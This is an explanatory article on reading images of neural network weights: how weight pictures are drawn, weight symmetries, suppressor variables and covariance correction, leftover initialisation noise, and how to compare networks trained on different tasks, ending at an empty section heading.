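# Interpreting the hidden weights of neural networks trained on different tasks

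## How a hidden unit's weights are drawn as a picture

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. They start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them in small steps, over many examples, until most of the outputs are right. Anyone with the finished network can read off every weight, but understanding what the weights mean is much harder. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compare the task to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program.

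One approach is to draw the weights as images for two networks that differ only in the task they learned. For example, one might learn to name digits and the other to name items of clothing. A systematic difference between their pictures should then come from the task, though this inference depends on the drawing method and on how closely the networks match in other respects.

### Layers, units and weights

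A network consists of layers of units. The input layer holds the input, which for a greyscale image is one number per pixel. The output layer holds one number per possible answer. Any layer between them is a hidden layer, and its units are hidden units (also called neurons).

A hidden unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds another learned number, the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common function keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. In symbols, the unit computes f(w·x + b), where f is the nonlinear function, x is the list of incoming numbers, w is the list of weights, b is the bias, and w·x means w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

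A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections, which the designer fixes before training. The seed is a number that initializes the random-number generator, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Training the same architecture on the same dataset with two different seeds produces two different sets of weights.

### From 784 weights to an image

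MNIST is a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels wide and 28 high. The computer unrolls each image into a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel. If every pixel connects to every hidden unit, each hidden unit has 784 weights. These can be arranged in the same grid as the pixels, with the weight on the top-left pixel at the top left. A colour scale then turns the value of each learned weight into a shade, and the resulting image is a weight picture.

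*Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, part of the documentation for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, does all of this in a short program. The program trains a network with 40 hidden units for eight passes through the data and reaches about 95% accuracy on digits kept out of training. The first-layer weights form a table with 784 rows and 40 columns, and each column becomes one picture. *The effects of cavitation position on the velocity of a laser-induced microjet* (2023) applies the same method to a network with five hidden units to find which features of the experimental images matter.

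The colour scale strongly affects how the weights look. scikit-learn's program uses one scale for all units, with black and white set at half the smallest and largest weights in the whole layer. This adds contrast to faint structure but makes all weights beyond those limits look equally black or white. The plotting code in Deep Learning Tutorials by default rescales each unit's weights separately to fill the range from 0 to 1. Suppose one unit has weights between −0.6 and 0.6 and another has weights between −0.006 and 0.006, little more than noise. The second unit's picture is almost uniformly grey on a shared scale, but separate scales give both pictures full contrast, so the specks in the second look as important as the strokes in the first.

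The shade that represents zero can also differ between pictures. The online book ml4a colours the lowest weight black and the highest white. Zero is then dark grey, a quarter of the way up the scale, for a unit whose weights run from −0.2 to 0.6, but light grey for one whose weights run from −0.6 to 0.2. So the same shade may mean no influence in one picture and a strong influence in another. When comparing tasks, it is safer to use a single scale, symmetric about zero, for every picture. Units with small weights then nearly vanish, so it helps to print each unit's largest weight beside its picture.

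### What a bright pixel means

The rule for reading a weight picture comes from the weighted sum. Think of w and x as arrows. Then

w·x = |w| |x| cos θ,

where |w| and |x| are the arrows' lengths (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and θ is the angle between them. After training, |w| is fixed. If all inputs have the same length too, only the angle can vary, and the sum is largest when θ is zero, that is, when x points along w. An input that points along w, folded back into its grid, has the same pattern as the weight picture. As Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018), in *How Neural Networks See (Part 1)*, teach it, a unit's sum is larger when the input looks like its weights.

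The arithmetic for a 3 by 3 image is short enough to check by hand. Here 0 stands for mid-grey, positive numbers for brighter pixels and negative numbers for darker ones. The edge unit has the weights (−1, 0, 1) in each of its three rows, so its picture is dark on the left and bright on the right. The uniform unit has the weight 0.816 everywhere. Both weight vectors have length √6, about 2.45, and so does every input in the table.

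| Input | Edge unit's sum | Uniform unit's sum |
|---|---|---|
| Dark left, bright right: every row (−1, 0, 1) | 6 | 0 |
| Bright left, dark right: every row (1, 0, −1) | −6 | 0 |
| Evenly bright: 0.816 everywhere | 0 | 6 |
| Dark top, bright bottom: rows of −1, 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bright right column only: every row (0, 0, 1.414) | 4.24 | 3.46 |

For the first input, each row adds (−1)(−1) + 0·0 + 1·1 = 2 to the edge unit's sum, so the three rows total 6. No input of this length can give a larger sum, because the maximum is |w| |x| = √6 × √6 = 6. The uniform unit weights every pixel of the same image equally, so the dark and bright columns cancel. The last input somewhat resembles both weight pictures and produces an intermediate sum in each unit.

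The condition about length matters because doubling the brightness in the last row of the table raises the edge unit's sum to 8.49, which is higher than the sum for the perfectly matching edge. McCormick (2014) notes that a high-contrast image can excite a unit more than a fainter, better-aligned one. He suspects that the interpretation still holds in practice because preprocessing tends to even out contrast. Guerzhoy and Zhang advise standardising every image before training for the same reason.

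The range of pixel values also affects how to read the picture. In the scikit-learn program, pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an input can't be darker than black. The input of a given length that gives the edge unit its largest sum therefore has a bright right column and is black everywhere else. The dark left side of the weight picture then means only that light there lowers the sum.

The picture also does not show how the rest of the network uses the unit's output, which depends on the outgoing weights. In ml4a's digit network with ten hidden units, the output for "0" has high weights from units whose pictures are bright around the rim and low weights from units whose pictures are bright in the middle, where a zero has its hole. A unit with a bright middle therefore counts against "0" and in favour of "1".

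### Weights that cancel noise

The reading rule identifies the input that drives a unit most strongly, but a picture of that input may not show what the unit detects in its training data. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows that this problem can arise even in a model with no hidden layer. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, even though the second sensor records none of the brain signal.

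The useless channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in channel one, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives channel two twice the weight of channel one. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the true class, compared with 0.83 for channel one alone and 0.04 for channel two alone.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, extended the argument to deep networks. They call the structured nuisance in the data the distractor. A good weight vector must be at right angles to the distractor, so the weights have to change when the distractor changes direction, even if the signal doesn't. If the noise is instead equally strong in every direction, there is no particular direction to cancel, and the smallest weight vector that recovers the signal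 points along it, so a picture of the weights shows the signal accurately. In VGG16, a convolutional image classifier, they found that directions estimated from data captured more of the information in each neuron's input than the weight vectors did, which suggests that real networks mostly have to deal with distractors.

Haufe and colleagues give a correction for linear models. With a single output, it amounts to multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs (the table of how each pair of channels varies together). In the heartbeat example, this turns (1, −1) into a multiple of (1, 0), which is the right answer. Neuroscientists still use the correction; *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity. But it requires the data as well as the weights. The underlying problem also complicates comparisons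 between tasks, since two sets of weight pictures may differ mostly because the images had different backgrounds and only slightly because of the objects to be named.

### Why the rule stops after the first layer

The inputs so far were pixels, but units in the second hidden layer receive the outputs of other units. If such a unit has 40 incoming weights, they could be arranged in a 5 by 8 grid, but which weights end up next to each other would depend only on how the units in the previous layer are numbered. Renumbering those units would scramble the picture without changing what the network computes.

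Convolutional networks are a partial exception. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The sums form a new grid, called a channel, and a layer usually reads and produces many channels. A colour photograph has three channels: red, green and blue. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer, each 11 by 11 pixels with three colour channels, so each filter can be drawn directly as a small colour image. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) points out that the channels in later layers no longer stand for colours.

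The weights between two convolutional layers still preserve position. Voss and colleagues describe these weights as an array with four dimensions: horizontal position, vertical position, incoming channel and outgoing channel. For any one pair of incoming and outgoing channels, the weights form a small grid whose left and right are the left and right of the image. A reader can see from the grid, for example, that whatever the incoming channel detects contributes positively to the outgoing channel when it is on the right and negatively when it is on the left, but must find out separately what the incoming channel detects. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus wrote in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that pictures of features were mostly limited to the first layer. Eight years later, Voss and colleagues still found it uncommon to look at weights beyond that layer.

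An activation map, which is easy to confuse with a weight picture, shows the values that a channel takes for one particular input. It changes with every new input, whereas the weights stay the same. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that draws these maps live from a webcam. One map from that work, reproduced in KTH's *Lecture 8* (2017), shows the 13 by 13 activations of the 151st channel in a network's fifth convolutional layer.

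A feature visualisation is an input optimised to excite a chosen unit. A computer starts from some image and changes its pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. Erhan and colleagues (2009) explored this as a way to show what a unit computes in any layer. In the first layer the method adds nothing new, because the best input has the same pattern as the unit's weights, as *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2* (2012) notes. In deeper layers the optimised image reflects all the layers below the unit. Zeiler and Fergus object that the method needs a carefully chosen starting image and gives no information about the range of other inputs that would excite the unit equally.

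### What a fair comparison holds fixed

If the digit network and the clothing network give different weight pictures, the task is only one of several possible causes. Longer training makes the pictures much smoother, according to scikit-learn, so the training length has to match. The architecture, the preprocessing and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), with all its settings, also have to match. Tasks with different numbers of answers need different output layers, but the hidden layers can still have the same architecture. Where the question allows it, the images should match too, with only the labels changing, because otherwise the distractors change along with the task. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* comes close to this design by comparing networks for many visual tasks while keeping architecture,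 training data and optimisation equivalent.

The starting weights should match as well, so that each hidden unit begins from the same random picture under both tasks, but the benefit is limited. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, changed one very slightly, and trained both on the same photographs in the same order. Changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to send the copies to different solutions. When the researchers blended the two trained networks' weights in varying proportions, the blends made larger errors than either network, a sign that the two had reached separate solutions. Reordering one network's units to match the other's did not remove the extra error. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the networks probably differed in what they computed, though they can't rule out that a better matching method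 would remove it.

If one weight can do that, a change of task presumably can too, because it alters the training updates from the first step. Unit 12 in the digit network and unit 12 in the clothing network may share only their starting weights. Wider, shallower networks were more stable in these experiments, though not completely stable, which is mildly encouraging for networks with a single hidden layer.

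A comparison between tasks needs a baseline of several seeds on one task. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights and all had an accuracy between 84.4% and 85.9%. They compared activations by checking whether two networks treated the same pairs of test images as similar or dissimilar. The networks agreed closely in the first layer, but agreement fell with depth, to 44% shared variance in this architecture and 71% in a second one. Training on entirely separate images of the same categories produced a drop of comparable size. A researcher with a single network per condition could therefore mistake the effect of a new seed for the effect of a new dataset, at least in the deeper layers.

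The order of the data can matter even when the starting weights are identical. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes models that began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in how the training examples were batched. In the two best configurations, one or two runs out of five did much worse than the rest on unfamiliar kinds of image. Visible structure can also vary between runs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps a small language model's sensitivities, rather than its weights, for four seeds. The overall shape recurs each time, but one conspicuous event in its development appears with only two of the four seeds.

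*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) uses the average distance between networks trained from different seeds as a baseline for judging other differences. The study of macaque V4 could not compute this baseline because only one network per task was available, a limitation it acknowledges. With five seeds for each of two tasks, there are 20 pairs of networks that share a task and 25 that don't, and five of those 25 can share their starting weights. A difference between the weight pictures is evidence about the task only if the 25 different-task pairs are further apart than the 20 same-task pairs.

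## What a network's behaviour does and does not fix about its weights

Networks trained from different seeds have different weights, and some of those differences have no effect on what the networks compute. A weight symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. If a network has such a symmetry, its behaviour can't determine its weights, and a picture of them shows one of many sets that would produce the same output. Other weights are arbitrary simply because the training data never affected them. Some weights that the task does determine only cancel noise, as in the heartbeat example.

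### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units and a single output. Its output is

y = a₁f(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂f(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₙf(wₙ·x + bₙ),

where wⱼ is the list of weights into unit j, bⱼ is its bias and aⱼ is the weight from unit j to the output. The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, so unit 3 and unit 7 can trade places, taking all their weights with them, and y stays the same. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, so a network whose units all differ has n! equivalent versions. For three units that is 6. For the 40 units in scikit-learn's digit network it is about 8 × 10⁴⁷.

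Reordering a network's hidden units moves the pictures of their weights around the page without changing them. This matters very little to a person looking at the page, but it makes a pixel-by-pixel comparison worthless. Subtracting each picture of a reordered copy from the original's picture in the same position makes the two networks appear to differ everywhere, even though they are identical except for the order of their units. Averaging the twelfth picture over several seeds is meaningless for the same reason.

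The standard approach is to align the networks before comparing them, by matching each unit in one to a unit in the other. Efficient algorithms can find the pairing with the smallest total difference without trying all n! pairings. But they pair every unit, so given two networks of 40 units they return 40 pairs, even if the digit network has a stroke detector with no counterpart in the clothing network. The distance that remains after matching therefore also needs to be compared with the distance between matched networks trained on the same task.

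Rescaling depends on the nonlinear function. The function that keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero has the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit. If c is any number above zero, then f(cz) = c f(z), and so

(a/c) f(cw·x + cb) = (a/c) c f(w·x + b) = a f(w·x + b).

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights w and bias b by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weight a by c leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, suppose a unit with w = (2, −1), b = 0 and a = 3 receives the input (1, 1). Its total is 1, so it adds 3 to the output. With c = 10, the weights become (20, −10) and 0.3, and the total becomes 10, so the unit still adds 3. Units with the S-shaped function tanh can't be rescaled this way, but because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of w, b and a together leaves the output unchanged. In a picture of the weights, this flip swaps light and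 dark.

Rescaling a unit changes the contrast of its picture but keeps the shapes. On a shared colour scale, a unit rescaled by c = 0.01 fades to grey, even though its outgoing weight has grown a hundredfold and its contribution is unchanged. Printing the unit's largest incoming weight beside the picture is then no longer enough. Normalisation solves this by dividing w and b by the length |w| and multiplying a by it. Every weight vector then has length 1, and the product |a||w|, which rescaling cannot change, roughly measures the unit's strength. The measure is rough because a unit with a large product and a very negative bias may stay at zero for almost every image. The product also needs to appear next to the picture, because normalising gives a unit full of noise the same contrast as a useful one.

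Weight decay, a training rule that penalises the sum of the squared weights, picks out one scale by itself. Suppose |w| = 8 and |a| = 2, which gives a penalty of 64 + 4 = 68. Multiplying w by c = ½ and dividing a by c makes both lengths 4 and reduces the penalty to 32, the lowest value any c can give. In general, the penalty is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. Networks that have trained long enough under weight decay should therefore have comparable scales, provided the penalty covers both layers equally.

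Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, use two further symmetries that change which pictures appear when each unit's incoming weights are drawn as an image. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values, so its picture could show anything without affecting the output. A unit can also be split into two copies with the same incoming weights and half the outgoing weight each, so the same picture appears twice. The first case is easy to detect from the outgoing weights. In the second, counting similar pictures would overstate how much the network relies on the stroke they show.

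### Mixing the units of a linear network

A linear network omits the nonlinear function. Write W₁ for the table of first-layer weights, with one row per hidden unit, so that each row is one weight picture, and W₂ for the table of output weights. The hidden layer is h = W₁x and the output is y = W₂h = W₂W₁x. Now take any square table Q that has an inverse Q⁻¹. Since Q⁻¹Q does nothing,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂(Q⁻¹Q)W₁ = W₂W₁.

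Each row of the new first layer, QW₁, is a weighted sum of the old rows, so each picture can become a blend of all the old ones. Some choices of Q only reorder or rescale the pictures, but most produce new ones.

In a small example with a 3 by 3 image, one unit responds to a vertical edge and another to a horizontal edge. Q replaces these two units with their sum and their difference.

| Row of the picture | Vertical-edge unit | Horizontal-edge unit | Sum | Difference |
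|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1, 0, 1 | −1, −1, −1 | −2, −1, 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Middle | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Bottom | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | −2, −1, 0 |

The second network's hidden weights, drawn as pictures, are two diagonal gradients. If the first network computes y = 3h₁ + h₂, the second computes the same y as 2(h₁ + h₂) + (h₁ − h₂). Someone interpreting the pictures would report detectors for vertical and horizontal edges in the first network and detectors for two diagonals in the second. No experiment on inputs and outputs could settle which description is right.

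ReLU prevents this mixing. If h₁ = 1 and h₂ = −1, applying ReLU to each and then adding gives 1, but adding first and then applying ReLU gives 0. The only tables Q that give the same result whether applied before or after ReLU are those that reorder units and rescale them by positive amounts. This is a good reason to take the picture of a single ReLU unit more seriously than that of a single linear unit. However, many large networks contain successive layers with no nonlinear function between them, and the units between those layers can still be mixed freely without changing the network's behaviour.

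In a linear network, the product W₂W₁ is the same for every choice of Q, so one can draw the product instead, with one picture per output. These pictures don't show the hidden layer.

### Solutions that could be an elephant

How much of this freedom remains depends on what other constraints the weights must satisfy. Braun and colleagues classified all the ways a two-layer linear network can reach the lowest possible squared error on its training data, assuming the hidden layer is wide enough. Their four classes differ in which quantity is as small as possible. In the table, "size" means the sum of the squared entries. An unseen direction is a pattern of input at right angles to every training example, such as a pixel that is always zero.

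| Class of solution | What is as small as possible | Similarities between hidden responses | First-layer weights on unseen directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General linear | Only the training error | Almost free | Free |
| Least-squares | Size of the product W₂W₁ | Almost free | Largely free, if W₂ ignores or cancels their effect |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden responses plus size of W₂ | Unique | Free |
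| Minimum weight norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Unique | Zero |

Braun and colleagues showed what "almost free" permits using a task with 16 items in a hierarchy. The input for each item is a list of 16 random numbers, and the target is a list of 31 ones and zeros that place it in the hierarchy. For example, a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable, but not a bird or furry. The network has 16 hidden units, so its hidden responses to all the items form a 16 by 16 grid. They found weights that solve the task while making this grid a picture of an elephant.

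The elephant consists of hidden responses, but it isn't hard to move into the weights. If each item had its own input pixel, set to 1 for that item and 0 otherwise, the response to an item would be the weights on its pixel, and W₁ itself would be the elephant. Whatever W₁ looks like, if it is invertible, the second layer can undo it and produce any desired map T, with W₂ = TW₁⁻¹.

Requiring either the weights or the representations to be as small as possible rules out the elephant network. The similarity between two items is calculated by multiplying their responses unit by unit and adding up the results. In the elephant network, these similarities have a conspicuous structure unrelated to the hierarchy. When the representations are as small as possible, items close in the hierarchy have similar responses. When the weights are as small as possible, the similarities combine the hierarchy with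 whatever resemblance the random inputs already had.

A rotation or reflection of the hidden layer remains possible even then, and it still changes every picture. If the sum and difference pictures are divided by √2, and their outgoing weights are multiplied by √2 to compensate, the squared weights of the whole network add up to 22, the same total as with the two edge detectors. A penalty on weight size therefore does not favour edges over diagonals, or the reverse. In both of the restricted classes, the hidden responses of Braun and colleagues' networks look arbitrary until one computes the similarities.

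The equations of the minimum-weight class still fix a quantity in the first layer for every pair of pixels. It is the product of the two pixels' weights in a hidden unit, summed over all hidden units. Rotations don't change this sum, so it depends only on the training data. An image of 784 pixels gives a 784 by 784 table of these sums, which removes the ambiguity but is considerably harder to read than the weights.

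The classification covers all solutions that exist, whether or not training would find them, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary training ends near a solution like the elephant example. That probably almost never happens. Braun and colleagues point to evidence that gradient descent tends to find solutions with small norms, and starting from small weights tends to produce task-specific hidden layers (the rich kind of training, in which hidden weights change a lot).

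In a nonlinear version, they trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then altered it until its hidden responses to 1,024 training images resembled two elephants, while keeping its predicted label for every training image the same. This is weaker than a symmetry because the output scores may change and the network may label unfamiliar images differently. In a stricter test, they took networks from eight random starts and applied only exact symmetries, including rescaling units, duplicating them and adding units with no outgoing weight. Test error stayed the same, so high accuracy is not evidence that a hidden layer's arrangement is specific to the task. However, when they randomly disturbed the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy sooner than the originals, although duplication averaged out some of the disturbance.

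Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden responses from another's, both for networks that computed the same function and for networks that computed different ones. The fit depended mostly on the networks' classes of solution and only slightly on whether their functions matched. An alignment that allows arbitrary linear mixing can therefore make two networks look alike when their tasks are different. The networks may even have identical first layers and differ only in W₂, so matching pictures of first-layer weights do not establish that the tasks match.

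### What remains of the random start

The last column of the table above matters in practice because something has to fill the unseen directions, and that is usually the random start. Let z = w·x + b be a unit's total for one training image, and let L be the error on that image. By the chain rule, the slope of the error with respect to the weight on pixel i is

∂L/∂wᵢ = (∂L/∂z) xᵢ.

The factor ∂L/∂z, written δ from here on, is one number for the whole unit. Gradient descent therefore subtracts a multiple of the entire input image from the unit's weights at each step. With a learning rate η and one image per step, the weights after T steps are

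w_final = w_start − η(δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δ_T x_T).

In *what do neural network weights reliably learn?*, Singh writes the trained first layer as the starting weights plus a part built from the inputs. If a pixel is zero in every image, that part is zero for the weights attached to the pixel, so training never changes them.

MNIST digits are centred on a black background, so many pixels near the corners are zero throughout training. Fang, Dong and Zhang (2019), in *Over Parameterized Two-level Neural Networks Can Learn Near Optimal Feature Representations*, trained networks with 100 hidden units on these digits and plotted the weights. Edges and task-specific patterns appear in the centre of the plots, while the corners look random, much as they did before training. The speckle in the corners comes from the random seed and is not learned detail. Replacing it with any other speckle would not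 change how the network labels the training digits.

Traces of the random initialization can also survive in the bright part of the picture. If two neighbouring pixels have equal values in every training image, their weights receive equal updates, so the difference between the weights stays at its initial value. Real neighbouring pixels are only approximately equal, so training changes the difference slowly. This may be one reason longer training makes the pictures smoother.

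Subtracting one overall mean from all pixels gives the black corner pixels a constant negative value, so their weights receive updates. These updates are the same for all the corner pixels, so the speckle keeps its texture and only shifts up or down uniformly. Popular optimisers such as Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, also leave a weight unchanged if its gradient is always zero. But if a pixel lights up in only a few images, Adam can give its weight steps as large as those in the centre.

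If a digit network and a clothing network start from the same seed, any pixels that are dark in both datasets end up with identical weights, which makes the networks look more similar than they are. With different seeds, the weights for those pixels are unrelated noise, which makes the networks look more different than they are. For plain gradient descent, subtracting the saved starting weights and plotting only the change removes the problem. Otherwise, if the training images are available, one can blank out every pixel that never varies.

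Weight decay also gradually removes the speckle. At each step it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, so a weight that gets no other updates shrinks to w_start(1 − ηλ)ᵗ after t steps. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the factor is 0.9999. Eight passes through MNIST's 60,000 training images in batches of 100 take 4,800 steps, after which 62% of the corner noise remains. After 50,000 steps less than 1% remains, and the corners are uniformly grey. This agrees with the classes of linear solution, where the smallest weights have no component in input directions absent from the training data. Keeping the hidden responses small has no effect on those components, because they never produce a response during training.

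Weight decay turns noisy corners grey, which makes them easier to read, but it also shrinks the other weights, including faint ones that the task needs. Random weights left in the corners can harm the network, because they affect its response to any later image with bright pixels there. Braun and colleagues found that networks with extra weights in directions absent from the training data were less robust to input noise.

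### Filters and patterns

Even a weight that the task determines completely can be misleading. In the heartbeat example from Haufe and colleagues, a sensor without any brain signal had a large weight. They explain the problem by distinguishing extraction filters from activation patterns. An extraction filter (unrelated to the filters of a convolutional layer) is the list of weights that recovers a signal from the channels. An activation pattern lists how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A unit's incoming weights are an extraction filter, but people who look for the shape of a digit in them are hoping to see an activation pattern.

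The heartbeat case is small enough to work through. Let s be the signal and d the noise, independent of each other, with

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal appears at full strength in the first channel and not at all in the second. For the filter, expand the weighted sum:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁s + (w₁ + w₂)d.

This equals s for every s and d only if w₁ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 0. The best weights are therefore (1, −1).

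The second weight depends on how the noise reaches the two channels. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the general formula. If the second sensor picks up the heartbeat at only a tenth of the strength, so that x₂ = 0.1d, the best weights become (1, −10). If it picks up the heartbeat upside down, as −0.1d, they become (1, 10). The pattern is (1, 0) in all three cases. The opposite error is also possible. If x₁ = s and x₂ is a noisy copy of s, the best weights are (1, 0), even though both channels contain the signal.

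An input like x₂, which has no statistical relation to the answer but improves the prediction, is a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) suggests lighting, weather and objects that block the view as possible suppressors in photographs. *EXACT* (2024) describes how blur alone can make a background pixel in a synthetic image a suppressor, by making it vary with a neighbouring pixel on the object.

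Haufe and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated grid of 8 by 8 channels, which is much like a weight picture. The signal had one blob in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. A much stronger distractor had blobs in the upper left and upper right. Over 100 simulated datasets, the weights of a linear classifier correlated at only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. Penalising the weights raised the correlation to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. Across datasets, all the classifiers consistently put large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal, because cancelling the distractor is part of the best solution. Repeating an experiment with more seeds would therefore not reveal the mistake.

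Regularisation is a weak remedy here, as Haufe and colleagues explain. A penalty that sets most weights to zero leaves fewer to interpret, but those that remain may not show where the signal is. A few channels may be enough to extract a signal that is present in many, and extracting a signal confined to one channel may require many others to remove the noise.

### What the covariance correction recovers

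The heartbeat example also shows why their covariance correction works. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the inputs, and suppose that s has variance 1 and d has variance 4. Then x₁ has variance 1 + 4 = 5, x₂ has variance 4, and the covariance between them is 4, because d is all that they share. Each entry of Σw is one row of Σ times the weights:

- first channel: 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1
- second channel: 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

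The result is (1, 0), the pattern. The correction works for any variances, because each entry of Σw is the covariance of one channel with the output w·x. Here the output is s, and x₂ doesn't vary with s, so the second entry is 0. In the 8 by 8 simulation, the corrected weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99.

The correction also removes the noisy corners from weight pictures without any weight decay. A pixel that never varies has zero covariance with every pixel, so its row of Σ is all zeros and the corrected picture is exactly zero there, whatever the initial random weights were.

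Researchers disagree about how often the correction is necessary. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, added artificial signals of varying strength to real recordings from 38 electrodes in one patient's brain. Linear classifiers ranked electrodes without a signal misleadingly high only when the added signal was weak, and those electrodes rarely reached the top ten. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted, but that it is hard to know in advance when. This is only partly reassuring, because they did not vary the correlation in noise between electrodes, which produces the misleading weights in Haufe and colleagues' argument.

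Whitening the inputs before training can keep weight off a channel that lacks the signal, but this depends on the whitening method. Whitening transforms the channels so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) notes that filter and pattern coincide only when the covariance is the same in every direction. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines several whitening methods on a two-channel problem of this kind. In the worked example, symmetric whitening, which changes the channels as little as possible, gives weights proportional to (0.83, −0.55), so the second channel still has a sizeable weight. Subtracting from x₁ whatever x₂ can predict gives (1, 0). Subtracting from x₂ whatever x₁ can predict puts weight on both channels again, so one must already know which channel lacks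 the signal to choose the right order.

The correction also changes what the picture shows. In the worked example, the classifier depends on the second channel, and shuffling that channel's values between examples adds an error to the output with eight times the variance of the signal. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) likewise finds that the pattern gives a suppressor no importance, while a method based on shuffling inputs gives it some. If the aim is to find out which pixels the network uses, (1, −1) is the correct answer, and the corrected picture does not show it.

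The corrected weights can sometimes be computed from the labelled data alone, without training a network. For a linear classifier fitted by least squares to two classes, they are proportional to the average image of one class minus the average image of the other. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation, the plain covariance between each channel and the class label recovered the pattern about as well as the corrected weights did. The correction is more informative for a hidden unit, because the unit's total is not the label, and the covariance of the pixels with that total depends on what the unit learned.

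Correcting first-layer weights by multiplying them by the covariance Σ of the training images makes the result depend on the images too, which complicates comparisons between tasks. If a digit network and a clothing network had identical first-layer weights, their corrected weights would still differ. Using the same images with different labels avoids this, since both networks then share one Σ. Where the images have to differ, showing the raw and corrected weights side by side at least lets readers see which differences were present before the correction.

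## Weight pictures from small networks trained on different image tasks

A researcher can look at every hidden weight in a small network and knows the task, having chosen the training labels. The researcher can therefore compare what a picture of the weights suggests about the task with what the network learned to do. An early comparison of this kind, from neuroscience, gave a reason to distrust the pictures.

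### Edge detectors in a network that estimates curvature

In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel reported that single neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond better to bars and edges than to spots of light. In *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (1987), Sejnowski and Lehky doubted most researchers' conclusion that these neurons detect the boundaries of objects. They pointed out that boundaries are rare in images, yet most cells in visual cortex prefer bars and edges. The same cells also respond more weakly to texture and gradual changes in brightness, and this activity might be useful too.

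Units that resemble bar and edge detectors could be used to estimate how a surface curves. The shading of a ball changes gradually across its surface, so it carries information about the ball's shape, although it also depends on where the light comes from and how the surface faces the viewer. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to recover surface curvature from shading. Its hidden units came to resemble bar and edge detectors, though it wasn't trained to detect either.

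A unit whose weights look like a bar detector can measure curvature when its input images show smooth, unmarked surfaces. For example, if a unit has the weights (−1, 2, −1) in each row, its picture is a bright vertical bar with dark sides. A thin white line on black, with rows of (0, 1, 0), adds 2 per row to the unit's sum. A matt upright cylinder lit from the viewer's direction has a brightness of 1 along the middle and √(1 − u²) at a distance of u radii to either side. If the outer pixels lie 0.6 radii from the middle, each row is (0.8, 1, 0.8) and adds 0.4. On a cylinder twice as wide, the same pixels lie 0.3 radii from the middle, and each row adds about 0.09. A flat, evenly lit surface adds nothing.

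The bar unit's contribution to the answer depends on where its output goes, as with the units in ml4a's digit network. In neuroscience terms, a unit's incoming weights form its receptive field and its outgoing weights form its projective field. Lehky and Sejnowski argue that a unit's function arises from both. The bar unit helps to find lines if its large outgoing weights lead to an output for "line here", and to measure shape if they lead to an output for "strongly curved".

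The argument does not require intervening on the units, because Lehky and Sejnowski set the task themselves and knew that it did not involve finding lines. It implies that two networks whose weight pictures show similar bars may have learned unrelated tasks.

### Telling same from different

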